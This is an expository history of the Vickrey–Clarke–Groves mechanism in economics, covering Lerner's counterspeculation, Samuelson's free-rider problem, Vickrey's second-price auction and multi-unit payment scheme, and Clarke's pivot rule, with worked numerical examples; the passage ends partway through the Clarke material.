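# The origins of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, 1961 to 1979

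## Why people misreport what a choice is worth to them

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is a method from economic theory for making a joint choice, such as who gets an object at an auction or whether a town builds a bridge. It selects the option worth most to the group and sets payments so that nobody gains by misstating what an option is worth to them. It is named after three economists who reached the idea while working on different problems. In 1961 William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, worked out such payments for auctions and for markets with few traders. Edward Clarke found a version for public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves found one for organisations in 1973. In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that, in a wide range of cases, no other payments serve this purpose.

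The best choice for a group depends on what each option is worth to each member, which only the members know. What they say about it affects both what they get and what they pay, so they often have a reason to misreport it.

### Three neighbours and a shared project

Neighbours A, B and C are deciding whether to pave a lane they all use, a project that would cost 300. The paved lane would be worth 180 to A, 90 to B and 60 to C, and leaving it as it is would be worth 0 to each of them. A person's valuation is what each possible outcome is worth to them in money, and only they know it.

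The three valuations add up to 330, so building leaves the group better off by 30. If each neighbour pays an equal share of 100, the net values are +80 for A, −10 for B and −40 for C, which also add up to 30. It is often easier to treat the share of 100 as part of the outcome and use these net values.

Allocative efficiency means choosing the outcome with the largest sum of valuations. Here that outcome is building the lane, which gives a sum of 30, compared with 0 for not building. An efficient outcome can still leave some people worse off, as it does B and C when the cost is shared equally. Transfers can fix this. A transfer is money that a person receives under the rules, and a negative transfer is a payment. If A paid 15 to B and 45 to C, A would gain 20 overall and the other two would gain 5 each. Those transfers sum to zero, so no money has to come from outside and none is left over,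 which economists call budget balance.

This arithmetic assumes quasilinear utility, which means that a person's welfare is u = v(x) + t, where x is the outcome, v(x) is the person's valuation of it and t is their transfer. The assumption rules out income effects, so A values the lane at 180 both before and after handing over 60. That seems reasonable when the sums are small beside people's incomes, but much less so for a project that would cost a year's pay. Under this assumption, moving money from one neighbour to another leaves the group's total welfare unchanged, so the group can decide what to build without first settling who pays.

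Someone still has to find out what each option is worth to each person. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and a set of transfers. If everyone reported honestly, almost any sensible rule would work.

Suppose the neighbours agree to build whenever the reported values reach 300, and to divide the cost in proportion to the reports. With honest reports, A pays 300 × 180/330, or about 164, while B pays about 82 and C about 55. Each pays less than the lane is worth to them. If A instead reports 155, the reports total 305, the project still goes ahead, and A pays 300 × 155/305, or about 152. Understating saves A about 11, which B and C pay instead. A could report as little as 150, pay exactly that, and keep the entire gain of 30.

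B and C can reason in the same way. If A reports 155, B reports 80 and C reports 50, the total is 285 and the lane stays unpaved, although paving it was worth more to them than it cost. None of them wanted this outcome, but each slightly understated the value of paving to lower their own bill and hoped that the others would not.

People can have a reason to misreport even when their reports don't affect their share of the cost. Suppose the neighbours split the cost equally, 100 each, and build if the reports total at least 300. Each report still affects whether the project goes ahead, and C, who would lose 40 if it did, would rather it did not. If A and B report honestly, C reports 0, which lowers the total to 270 and blocks an efficient project. B, who would lose 10, has the same motive.

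A can respond by exaggerating. If A reports 300, A gets the lane whatever B and C report. With these numbers, the result happens to be efficient. But if the lane had been worth 110 to A, the three valuations would have summed to 260, and A would still have reported 300 to gain 10. The group would then have spent 300 on something worth 260. Under equal shares, the reports show who is for the project and who is against it, but not how much it is worth to each of them.

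### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium

Under equal shares, reporting 0 is a dominant strategy for C, meaning that it is at least as good as any other action whatever everyone else does. C doesn't need to know anything about A or B, including how honest they are. Either C's report of 0 stops the project, or the project goes ahead and no other report by C would have stopped it.

When each person's share of the cost depends on the reports, A has no dominant strategy, because A's best report depends on what B and C report. If they report 90 and 60, A should report 150, just enough to bring the total to 300. If they report 80 and 50, A should report 170. But if they report 60 and 50, A would have to report 190 and pay 190 for a lane worth 180, so A does better to let the project drop.

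For situations like this one, game theorists use a weaker idea, the Nash equilibrium, in which each person's action is best against what the others actually do but need not be best against anything else they might have done. Reports of 150, 90 and 60 form a Nash equilibrium under the proportional rule, because anyone who reports less stops the project and anyone who reports more just pays more. Reports of 160, 85 and 55 form another. So do three reports of 0, because A alone would then have to report and pay 300 to get the lane. The same rule and the same neighbours can therefore lead to building or to not building, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which.

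People would also need some way to learn what the others are doing. Vickrey, who used Nash's concept to analyse one type of auction, suggested that a player might learn this by watching enough plays of the game or by reading an analysis of it. That is plausible for dealers who bid every morning, but neighbours who pave one lane in twenty years don't get that practice.

Every combination of dominant strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria involve no dominant strategy, so dominance is the stronger condition. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or truthful, if reporting one's true valuation is a dominant strategy. This appeals to people who design rules because participants can answer honestly without studying each other.

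It is easy to design a rule that gets honest reports, but hard to design one that also gets the efficient outcome. If the neighbours fix equal shares and take a majority vote, none of them can gain by voting against their own interest. But B and C vote no and defeat the lane by two to one, even though it would bring a net gain of 30.

### Lerner's board and the missing price

Economists had seen this problem in ordinary markets well before 1961. A seller big enough to move the price can gain by selling less. Suppose a producer can sell ten units at 20 each, or eleven units at 19. The eleventh unit raises revenue only from 200 to 209. If it costs 15 to make, the producer stops at ten, although a buyer would have paid 19 for one more. Large buyers can likewise buy less to keep the price down.

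Abba Lerner proposed a remedy, which he called "counterspeculation", in *The Economics of Control* (1944). As Milton Friedman's review, *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947), describes it, the government guarantees to buy an unlimited amount at a fixed price from sellers who would otherwise be monopolists, and to sell an unlimited amount at a fixed price to buyers who would otherwise dominate the market. With a guaranteed price of 19, the producer makes the eleventh unit because it brings in 19 and no longer lowers the price of the other ten. If the guaranteed price is also the competitive price, meaning the price that would prevail if no trader could influence it, the government can resell what it has bought without loss.

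Reviewers raised practical objections to the plan. Friedman pointed out that the state would also have to make its price a ceiling on private sales, and that the scheme fails where costs keep falling as output grows, because a price equal to marginal cost would bankrupt the firms. In *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, the British economist James Meade (1945) raised the more basic question of where the state would get goods to sell cheaply if producers were holding back output. It might have to buy at the monopoly price, resell at a loss, and still run short. Meade thought that state production might fill the gap, but then the state's factories would be restraining the monopoly, and counterspeculation would add little.

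Lerner gave a Board of Counterspeculation the job of estimating the competitive price and was, in Friedman's words, "quite sanguine" about its ability to do so. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) notes that Lerner expected the board's trading profits and losses to roughly cancel out as its estimates improved. It adds that traders will behave competitively only if the estimate is right, they believe that nothing they do will change it, and they cannot collude. Lerner did not suggest how the board would learn the buyers' and sellers' schedules without giving them a chance to distort the estimate.

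Vickrey begins with that omission, remarking that many economists regarded counterspeculation as one more of their discipline's "empty boxes". A marketing agency has to get much of the information it needs from the traders. Buyers who understate their demand make the competitive price look lower than it is, and sellers who understate their supply make it look higher. Both can back up these reports by cutting their actual purchases or sales until the agency concedes. Vickrey allows that an agency might detect this if conditions never changed. But when the right price keeps moving, the agency has to track it while persuading traders that their behaviour doesn't affect later prices. Freezing the price doesn't solve the problem, since even a small error invites speculation against the official price.

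Vickrey therefore asked for a mechanism instead of the well-informed board Lerner had wanted. The mechanism had to make traders want to give the agency unbiased reports of what each extra unit costs every seller and is worth to every buyer, at least over a range of prices sure to include the competitive one. He proposed a payment scheme for markets with many units and a second-price auction for a single object.

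### Samuelson and the free rider

Unlike the goods in Lerner's markets, the neighbours' lane is shared by all three of them. Paul Samuelson's 1954 article on public expenditure defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption takes nothing away from anybody else's. Economists now usually add Richard Musgrave's condition that it must be impossible to keep non-payers out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example.

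To find the efficient quantity of bread, a planner adds up the loaves that people want at a given price. With a public good, everyone gets the same quantity, so the planner adds up what each person would pay for a little more of it and compares that sum with the cost. The neighbours' comparison of 330 with 300 applies the same test to a yes-or-no choice. In *The Economist as Social Physician*, J. Daniel Hammond, a historian of economics, traces the argument through Samuelson's papers. He recounts that Samuelson held that a planner with sufficient knowledge could always locate the best outcome, so that the solution "exists" and "the problem is how to 'find' it".

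Voluntary contributions do not reveal what a good is worth to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150. If both contribute, each gains 25. If only one does, that person pays the full cost and loses 50, while the other gains 100. Not contributing is a dominant strategy for both, so the station never goes on air. Someone who enjoys a good and leaves the cost to others is called a free rider.

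Economists call taxes set by each citizen's marginal benefit Lindahl taxes, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. These taxes would lead to an efficient result if the government knew everyone's preferences. But it has to ask, and people can lower their tax by understating their benefit, which was the neighbours' first problem. The temptation is stronger in a large city than in the lane, because one resident's understatement cuts that resident's bill but hardly endangers the project.

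Samuelson put this in the form of a thought experiment, which Tideman and Plassmann quote at length. Imagine that a society trains all its members to reveal their preferences faithfully in response to prices or questionnaires. Any one of them could still "snatch some selfish benefit" by departing from the training, in a way that competitive pricing of private goods does not allow. The contrast is clearest with examples that Samuelson used a year later, bread and an outdoor circus. A shopper who pretends to want less bread goes home with less bread. A resident who pretends not to care for the circus pays less towards it and watches the same show. (The bread half of the contrast does depend on there being many buyers. In the thin markets that worried Lerner and Vickrey, a large buyer can profit by feigning a small appetite.)

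In his 1955 follow-up, *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson said his earlier article had demonstrated the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the optimum. He also said the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had been right to worry about "ever getting men to reveal their tastes". According to Tideman and Plassmann, Samuelson's conclusion persuaded many economists that there was no point in looking for an efficient way to provide public goods.

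Samuelson's two-and-a-half-page article makes its case about incentives in a paragraph of prose, with no theorem covering every possible rule. It shows convincingly that people will misreport what a choice is worth to them when their taxes follow their reports in the obvious way. Samuelson did not examine other ways of attaching payments to reports, such as Clarke's pivot rule of 1971.

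## Vickrey 1961: the second-price auction and the payment scheme for many units

Vickrey looked for rules under which what people pay does not depend on what they report. In the simplest case he studied, your bid determines whether you win an object, and other people's bids determine what you pay for it.

Suppose A, B and C are competing for the only parking space on their lane. It is worth 180 to A, 90 to B and 60 to C, the same figures as for the paved lane, but only one of them can have the space. If an auctioneer calls out rising prices, C drops out at about 60 and B at about 90, so A gets the space for about 90. This is efficient because the space goes to the person who values it most.

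Governments and firms more often sell property and award contracts by sealed bids, and the winner usually pays what they bid. Vickrey pointed out that this first-price auction is the same game as the Dutch auction used in the flower trade, in which the price falls until someone claims the lot. In both, each bidder must choose a price without seeing anyone else's. Bidding their full valuation leaves them no gain from winning, and bidding less raises the risk of losing, so the best bid depends on what they expect rivals to bid.

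Vickrey asked whether a sealed-bid rule would work like the rising auction. He proposed what economists now call the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the neighbours bid honestly, A wins the space and pays 90.

### Why honest bidding is a dominant strategy

Suppose a bidder values the object at v, and the highest bid from anyone else is h. An honest bid of v wins when h is below v, and the bidder gains v − h. When h is above v, the bidder loses, pays nothing and gains nothing.

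Now suppose the bidder bids less than v. If h is below the lower bid, the bidder still wins and pays h. If h is above v, the bidder loses either way. The lower bid changes the outcome only when h falls between that bid and v, and then the bidder misses an object that would have cost less than it was worth. If A bids 80 for the parking space, B gets it and A gives up a gain of 90.

Bidding more than v changes the result only when h lies between v and the bidder's inflated bid. The bidder then wins but pays h, which is more than the object is worth to them. If B bids 200, B wins the space, pays A's bid of 180 for something worth 90, and ends up 90 worse off.

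No other bid does better than the bidder's own value v, whatever the highest rival bid h turns out to be, so bidding v is a dominant strategy. This holds even if the rivals aren't honest or sensible. Vickrey thought the auction would also save bidders the expense of sizing up the market, which might attract more of them.

Vickrey added the condition that bidders do not collude. If A persuades B to stay away, the price falls from 90 to 60, and A can share the saving of 30 with B, who would have lost anyway. Bidders can do the same in a rising auction. Vickrey also worried that a seller might slip in a late bid just below the top one, and suggested that a trusted third party hold the bids and deliver them to the seller all together.

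Charging the winner the third-highest bid would not improve on the second-price auction, because bidding one's true value would no longer be the best strategy. B, who values the space at 90, would want to outbid A and pay C's bid of 60.

### What the seller gets

A would not have bid 180 under a rule that made A pay its bid, so a seller who collects 90 may feel cheated but would not have collected 180 under that rule.

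To compare the two rules, Vickrey took N bidders whose valuations are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first-price auction, the equilibrium is for each to bid (N − 1)/N of their valuation, which means half with two bidders and nine-tenths with ten. To check this, suppose the others follow the rule and one bidder, with valuation v, bids as if it were z. That bidder wins if the other N − 1 valuations are all below z, which has probability z^(N−1), so the expected gain is

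z^(N−1) × [v − (N − 1)z/N].

The slope of this expression with respect to z is (N − 1)z^(N−2)(v − z). The gain therefore rises until z reaches v and falls afterwards, so the bidder does best by following the rule. It is a Nash equilibrium for every bidder to follow the rule, but the rule is not a dominant strategy.

The highest of the N valuations averages N/(N + 1). In a first-price auction, the winner bids (N − 1)/N of their valuation, so revenue averages (N − 1)/(N + 1). The second-highest valuation has the same average, so the seller can expect the same revenue from either auction: one-third with two bidders and 0.8 with nine.

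Second-price revenue varies more from sale to sale than first-price revenue. If two bidders have valuations of 0.9 and 0.2, the first-price auction brings 0.45 and the second-price auction 0.2. If the valuations are 0.9 and 0.8, the auctions bring 0.45 and 0.8. Vickrey calculated that, with N bidders, the variance of the price is 2N/(N − 1) times as large under the second-price rule, which is four times with two bidders and about twice with many. The variance of the winner's gain is N² times as large. Traders who dislike risk might therefore prefer first-price bidding. Vickrey's summary extends the equality of average prices to symmetrical bidders in general, but his proof covers only uniformly distributed valuations.

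The equality can fail when bidders differ. Vickrey worked out a case in which bidder 1's valuation is again anywhere between 0 and 1, while bidder 2's is a fixed number a that both bidders know. For a up to 1, the average second-price revenue is a − a²/2. In the first-price auction, bidder 2 has to randomise, because bidder 1 would outbid any predictable bid whenever that was profitable. If a is 0.8, bidder 2's bids range from 0.4 to 0.64.

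Vickrey found that first-price bidding gives the seller a higher average price than the second-price rule once a exceeds about 0.43. At a = 0.8, his formulas give about 0.57 under first-price bidding and 0.48 under the second-price rule. At a = 0.2, the second-price rule gives slightly more, 0.18 compared with about 0.17. The advantage of first-price bidding is easiest to explain when a is 2 or more. Bidder 2 would then lose so much by being outbid that they bid 1 to be sure of winning. Under the second-price rule, they would pay bidder 1's valuation, which averages one-half.

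So the seller can lose from the change, sometimes heavily. But the combined gain to seller and bidders never falls, because the second-price auction always gives the object to the person who values it most, while the first-price auction sometimes doesn't when bidders are unequal. Vickrey guessed that in active markets the differences between bidders would rarely be large and obvious enough for anyone to predict a loss. He admitted that he was extrapolating from a single example.

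### Selling more than one unit

The second-price rule extends easily to several identical units if each bidder wants only one. The highest bidders win, and all pay the highest losing bid. No winner's bid affects the price, so bidding one's true value is still a dominant strategy.

Vickrey warned that this fails when a bidder wants two units. Suppose a seller has two loads of gravel. A values the first load at 10 and a second at 9, while B values them at 8 and 3. If both bid their true values, the bids in order are 10, 9, 8 and 3. A wins both loads at 8 each, pays 16, and gains 3.

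A can do better by pretending not to want the second load. A and B then get one each, the first rejected bid is B's 3, and A gains 7. The group loses 1 in total value, because the second load goes to B, who values it at 8, instead of to A, who values it at 9. B has a reason to hide demand too, because if both bid for only one load, no bid is rejected and the seller has to give the gravel away.

Economists later called this behaviour demand reduction. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) showed that it generally leads to inefficient outcomes, whether all winners pay the same price or each pays their own bids.

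Vickrey had already given a remedy in the first section of his paper. Under his rule, A pays the value that B loses because A takes part. Without A, B would have had both loads, worth 8 + 3 = 11. If A bids honestly, A wins both loads, pays 11 and gains 8. If A hides the demand for the second load, B gets one load and loses only the other, worth 3. A then pays 3 and gains only 7. In effect, A buys the first load for 3 and the second for 8, and the second is worth buying because A values it at 9.

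The seller receives 11, whereas honest bids at a uniform price would bring 16. But a uniform price gives A and B a reason to understate their demand, and the seller then gets 6 if only A does so, or nothing if both do. Vickrey allowed for this by noting that the relevant comparison was with the revenue a seller could actually secure by another method.

### Schedules in place of single bids

Vickrey had designed the rule for a marketing agency that would do the work of Lerner's board and handle all trade in a commodity. Sellers report their costs and buyers their valuations, unit by unit. The agency adds up these schedules, finds the price at which supply equals demand, and uses that price to work out how much each participant should sell or buy.

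The scheme calculates what each trader receives or pays unit by unit, instead of applying that price to every unit. For each unit, a seller gets the price that would have balanced the market if that seller had stopped at that unit and everyone else had behaved competitively. A seller's first units therefore earn more than the competitive price, because supply would have been smaller if the seller had stopped there. The same calculation for buyers makes their first units cost less than the competitive price.

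Each trader's payment depends on the other traders' schedules and the quantity traded, so misreporting can change the payment only by changing the quantity. A seller who understates their costs has to supply extra units at a loss, while one who overstates them loses profitable sales. The second-price auction applies the same principle to a single unit, and Tideman and Plassmann describe the many-unit scheme as a continuous, many-person version of that auction.

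Vickrey noticed that the scheme could be manipulated even without open collusion. If traders are confident that the price will fall within a narrow range, they can distort the parts of their schedules outside that range without changing how much anyone trades. A seller who does this raises the payments to other sellers without raising its own, so sellers as a group would gain if they all did it. The allocation would still be efficient, but the agency would pay more.

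Even without such distortions, the agency runs a deficit. Suppose one seller can produce a unit for 6 and one buyer values it at 10. The seller receives 10, the unit's value to the buyer, and the buyer pays 6, the seller's cost of producing it. The agency must cover the difference of 4, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

Vickrey considered the scheme's need for public money its basic drawback. Raising that money is costly in itself, and taxes distort choices elsewhere in the economy, so he doubted that the gains could justify the expense of a full scheme. He also objected that the scheme favoured large traders, who would sell at a higher average price and buy at a lower one.

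His third objection was that the scheme rewarded mergers. In the gravel example, if A were two separate people, one valuing a single load at 10 and the other at 9, each would displace B's claim to a load worth 8, so together they would pay 16. If they merged into one buyer, they would pay 11 for the same gravel.

He looked for cheaper versions, but they all seemed to need outside information about the competitive price or to bring back a reason to misreport. He observed this but did not prove it. In the trade above, for example, the agency could balance its books by fixing a price of 8, but it would have to know beforehand that 8 lay between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. If it split the difference between their reports, each would gain by misreporting. Vickrey thought it unlikely that anyone would adopt such a scheme, so he moved on to auctions, which were closer to existing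 practice.

### Goethe and the stamp dealers

People used the second-price rule long before Vickrey, though economists often call it the Vickrey auction. In January 1797 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg. Goethe gave an intermediary, Böttiger, a sealed note stating the fee he wanted. If Vieweg offered less than that fee, there would be no deal, and if he offered more, he would pay only the fee in the note.

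Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, argue that the note turned Goethe into a second bidder. Vieweg's offer decided whether he got the poem but not what he paid for it, so he did best to offer his full valuation. Goethe did not explain the plan, but Moldovanu and Tietzel think he wanted to find out what his work was worth to publishers, who kept their sales figures to themselves. If so, Böttiger spoiled the plan by writing to Vieweg that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, which equaled the 1,000 talers in the note. Vieweg offered exactly that amount.

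Stamp dealers routinely used the second-price rule. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, traces it to collectors who wanted to bid at New York auctions without attending. In 1878 the dealer William P. Brown arranged for agents to bid on their behalf free of charge. If two absent collectors sent in limits of 20 and 25 cents, the agent would start the bidding at 21, and the collector with the 25-cent limit would get the lot at that price unless somebody in the room bid higher.

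The earliest sale Lucking-Reiley found that used this rule with sealed bids alone was held in 1893 by Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts. The firm announced that each lot would sell for 1 to 10 cents more than the second-highest bid. It called this a "genuine AUCTION sale", unlike the usual mail sale in which winners paid their own bids. Brown adopted the rule in 1897, explaining to customers that a winner who bid $10 would pay $2.10 if the next-highest bid was $2. A collector of auction catalogues estimated for Lucking-Reiley that at least several hundred firms had used the rule before 1961.

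Some of them ran into the problem Vickrey had foreseen. Jeff Purser, who held stamp auctions in the 1980s, told Lucking-Reiley that he had once charged a trusting customer the full amount of his bids because a bank loan was due. Purser's wife objected, and he recalculated the invoices.

Vickrey therefore did not invent the second-price auction, although nothing suggests that he knew of these examples. The stamp dealers also understood that their rule gave the same result as a rising auction. Lucking-Reiley credits Vickrey with being the first economist to point out this equivalence formally, and does not question the originality of his equilibrium analysis or revenue comparison. Goethe and the dealers sold one item at a time, so their auctions were not precedents for Vickrey's scheme for many units.

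### The 1996 Nobel Prize

Economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade, according to Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006). In October 1996 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him and James Mirrlees of Cambridge the Nobel prize in economics for their work on incentives under asymmetric information, where some people know things that others don't.

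In his *Award ceremony speech* on the Academy's behalf, Näslund credited Vickrey with showing that bidders benefit from revealing their true willingness to pay if the winner pays the next-highest bid. He said this price reflects the object's "social opportunity cost", which for the parking space is the 90 it would have been worth to B. He also praised Vickrey's 1945 work on income tax, which set out a problem that Mirrlees solved 26 years later. Näslund did not mention the payment scheme for many units.

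Vickrey died on 11 October, three days after the announcement. Lowell Harriss, a friend and colleague from Columbia University, received the prize on behalf of Vickrey's widow. In those three days Vickrey talked to reporters at length but showed little enthusiasm for his work on auctions. *Professor William Vickrey* (O'Flaherty 1996), an obituary by a Columbia colleague, quotes him as calling it "one of my digressions into abstract economics" and of minor significance for human welfare at best.

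Drèze (1998), in *William S. Vickrey*, found the remark surprising because governments were by then using auction theory to sell radio spectrum. Columbia University's *Nobelist Vickrey* reports that Shirley Johnson, a friend for more than thirty years, thought that the remark was Vickrey's idiosyncratic form of modesty and that journalists had misunderstood it. O'Flaherty took it more literally, writing that auctions were not among the ideas Vickrey cared about most. Drèze recalls that Vickrey preferred to talk about his early tax proposals and about unemployment. The 1961 paper gives some reason to take Vickrey at his word. He doubted that anyone would put its most general idea into practice, so he dropped it after a few pages.

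## Clarke 1971: the pivot rule for public goods

Vickrey's payments were for goods that one person buys and uses. Ten years later Edward Clarke, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, found payments that serve the same purpose for goods that people share. Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) starts from Samuelson's free-rider problem and does not cite Vickrey. Tideman and Tullock write in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976) that Clarke did not know Vickrey's work.

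### A fixed charge and a variable charge

Clarke's paper is about how much of a public good to buy, so the paved lane, a yes-or-no choice, doesn't quite fit. Suppose instead that the three neighbours want to light the lane, and that each hour of light per night costs 30 a year. Before anyone reports anything, a court or the government assigns each person a price, which is their share of the cost of each unit. The shares can be arbitrary, but they must add up to the unit's cost and not depend on what people report. Here each neighbour's assigned price is 10.

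Each person then reports a demand schedule, which shows what a little more light is worth to them at each quantity. With q hours already, another hour is worth 24 − q to A, 15 − q to B and 9 − q to C. These add up to 48 − 3q, which falls to the cost of 30 at six hours, so the neighbours buy six. This is the efficient quantity by Samuelson's test.

To work out what A pays, Clarke subtracts the other people's demand from the cost and calls the remainder A's derived supply price. B and C together report 24 − 2q, so A's derived supply price is 30 − (24 − 2q) = 6 + 2q. If A reported nothing, the scheme would treat A as willing to pay 10 for every hour, and the neighbours would buy two hours, the quantity at which 6 + 2q equals 10. A's fixed charge is the assigned price for those two hours, or 20. A's variable charge covers the further hours up to six at the derived supply price. It equals the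 area under 6 + 2q between 2 and 6, or 56, so A pays 76 in total.

C wants less light than the others. Without C's report, the neighbours would buy 9.5 hours, so C's fixed charge is 95. C's report reduces the quantity to six hours, which gives C a rebate (a variable charge of −22.75), so C pays 72.25.

### From the two-part charge to the pivot rule

Let c be the cost of a unit, p_i person i's assigned price, r_j(q) the demand that person j reports, and q* the quantity bought. Let q_i be the quantity the group would have bought without i's report. The derived price is s_i(q) = c − Σ r_j(q), summing over everyone except i, and Clarke's charge is

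p_i q_i + ∫ s_i(q) dq, with the integral running from q_i to q*.

Charging the assigned price on all of q*, and correcting for the difference, gives the same total:

p_i q* + ∫ [s_i(q) − p_i] dq.

Since c − p_i is the sum of the other people's assigned prices, the term in brackets equals Σ [p_j − r_j(q)], summed over everyone except i. This is what the others pay for a further unit minus what they say it is worth to them, so the integral is their combined loss when the quantity moves from q_i to q*. In the lighting example, A's share of the cost of six hours is 60. B and C pay 80 for the last four hours, which are worth 64 to them, so they lose 16. A's total payment is 60 + 16 = 76, as before.

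This is the pivot rule, under which each person pays a charge equal to the loss that their report causes the others by changing the outcome. Here they pay it on top of their assigned share of the cost. Clarke did not write the charge in this form or use the word "pivot". Tideman and Tullock restated it this way and named it the "Clarke tax". The tax is never negative, because q_i is the best quantity for the others at their assigned prices. The payments therefore always cover the cost, so the scheme avoids the deficit that had discouraged Vickrey.

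The second-price auction is a special case of Clarke's pivot rule. Tideman and Plassmann point out that the two rules are identical when the choice is which of two bidders gets an object.

### Why an honest report is best

Clarke's argument for truth-telling has two steps. In the first, each person takes the others' reports as given. A cannot change the fixed charge, which depends only on A's assigned price and on what B and C report. A can only choose a quantity on the derived price schedule, and does best by increasing it until a little more light is worth no more than it costs. A doesn't know that schedule in advance, but reporting demand honestly leads to the right quantity whatever the derived prices turn out to be.

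If A understates demand as 18 − q, the neighbours buy four hours of light instead of six. A saves 32 but gives up light worth 38, a net loss of 6. If A overstates demand as 30 − q, they buy eight hours, and A pays 40 more for extra light worth 34, again a net loss of 6.

In the second step, Clarke considers whether A could gain by misreporting to influence what B and C report. Under Lindahl taxes this can work, because a lower report from A raises the price that B faces, and B adjusts to it. Under Clarke's scheme, B's honest schedule is best at any price, so B has no reason to adjust. Clarke noticed that this holds only if B reports the whole schedule. If B named only the quantity that looked best given A's report, A could anticipate and exploit that. Clarke never uses the term "dominant strategy", and his proof consists of prose and diagrams, but the first step contains the essential argument.

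Clarke assumed that the good's cost is constant and that people's demand for it does not depend on their income, which amounts to quasilinear utility. He also assumed that people accept their assigned prices and make no side deals. Without the income assumption, a person could not fill in a demand schedule before knowing their charge, which depends on the others' schedules. Tideman and Tullock thought the charges would be too small for this to matter in practice. Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, was more concerned that people may start to behave strategically if they must report a schedule without the information needed to work it out.

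### The three neighbours

For the paved lane, each neighbour's assigned share is 100, and the net values are +80 for A, −10 for B and −40 for C. In the version that textbooks such as Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) now teach, a person is pivotal if the decision would be different without their report, and only pivotal people pay anything beyond their share.

With all three reports the total is +30, so the neighbours build. Without A's report it would be −50 and they would not build. A is therefore pivotal and pays 50, the amount that B and C together lose from building. With the share of 100, A pays 150 for a lane worth 180 and gains 30. Without B's report the total would be +40, and without C's it would be +70. The neighbours would build in both cases, so B and C pay only their shares.

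C could stop the project by reporting a loss of more than 70. But C would then be pivotal and would pay 70, the combined gain that A and B would lose, to avoid a loss of 40. B could also stop the project, but would have to pay 40 to avoid a loss of 10. If A reported a net value below 50, the project would fail and A would lose the gain of 30.

Tideman and Tullock acknowledged that the scheme leaves losses like those of B and C uncompensated. A promise of compensation would lead B and C to report larger losses. Tideman and Tullock compared this with majority rule, which also makes the losing side accept the result, and suggested constitutional limits on what a group may propose. Otherwise, a town could vote to turn somebody's house into a park.

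Who pays extra and who gains depends on the assigned shares. If the shares had been 165, 80 and 55, the net values would have been +15, +10 and +5. Nobody would have been pivotal, so nobody would have paid extra, and all three would have gained. But whoever set those shares would have needed a good estimate of the valuations beforehand. Tideman and Tullock proposed hiring a tax setter and deducting a multiple of the Clarke taxes from that person's pay. The setter could use statistics about people but not their earlier reports, since people would otherwise misreport now to get a lower share later.

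### The money left over

The neighbours pay 350 for a project that costs 300. If the extra 50 goes to waste, A is up 30, B is down 10 and C is down 40, so together they are 20 worse off than if the lane had stayed unpaved. Paving is still the efficient choice, but the 50 wasted exceeds the project's net benefit of 30.

They cannot split the 50 three ways, because B could then raise B's third from about 17 to about 26 by reporting −39 instead of −10. The lane would still go ahead, with a total of +1, but A's charge would rise to 79. Tideman and Tullock therefore said that the money must be wasted or given to outsiders, and suggested that pairs of communities could swap their surpluses. They thought that equal division would do little harm with more than a hundred or so voters.

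Martin Bailey later suggested a refund that its recipient cannot influence. As Tideman and Plassmann describe it, each person gets a fraction of the surplus that the group would have collected without their report. With three people, the fraction is a quarter. Without B's report, A would have paid 40, so B gets 10. Without C's report, A would have paid 10, so C gets 2.50. A gets nothing, and 37.50 is left over. Economists later proved that no choice of payments removes the imbalance in every case.

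Clarke argued that the surplus would usually be too small for anyone to bother about. He put it, as a fraction of the cost, at

E = (D²/2)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of people and D is the relative gap between their assigned and derived prices at the quantity bought. With eleven people and a gap of ten per cent, E is 0.005/10, or 0.0005. The gap enters as a square because a larger gap increases both the distance by which a person's report moves the quantity and the others' loss on each unit of that distance.

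The formula assumes that everyone has the same relative gap and a demand elasticity of one, so a one per cent cut in price raises the quantity they want by one per cent. The ten per cent gap is a more doubtful assumption, because the authority must already have guessed what the last unit is worth to each person to within a tenth. With a gap of fifty per cent, the surplus for eleven people is 1.25 per cent of the cost, 25 times the surplus with a ten per cent gap. In the lighting example, the gaps are 80, 10 and 70 per cent, and the surplus is 28.50 on a cost of 180, or about 16 per cent.

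The estimate also does not apply to yes-or-no choices. Suppose eleven people would each pay 100 towards a project costing 1,100. The project is worth 109 to six of them and 90 to the other five, so no one's value differs from their share of the cost by more than ten per cent. The net values add up to +4 and the project goes ahead. If any one of the six supporters were left out, the total would be −5, so each supporter pays a tax of 5. These taxes produce a surplus of 30, or 2.7 per cent of the project's cost, which is more than fifty times Clarke's figure.

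The surplus from Clarke taxes is less of a problem in larger groups. Tideman and Tullock estimated that the taxes would total roughly one person's share of the cost, or about $2,000 for a vote on the whole US federal budget. This order-of-magnitude estimate assumed that the gaps between assigned prices and valuations shrink as the population grows. Sinn proved more generally that, for choices of quantity, the surplus vanishes as a fraction of the cost if the relative spreads of valuations and of tax shares both grow more slowly than the square root of the population. For the pivot rule, Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976) showed in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free Rider Problem* that the expected payment per head goes to zero as the group grows if valuations are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

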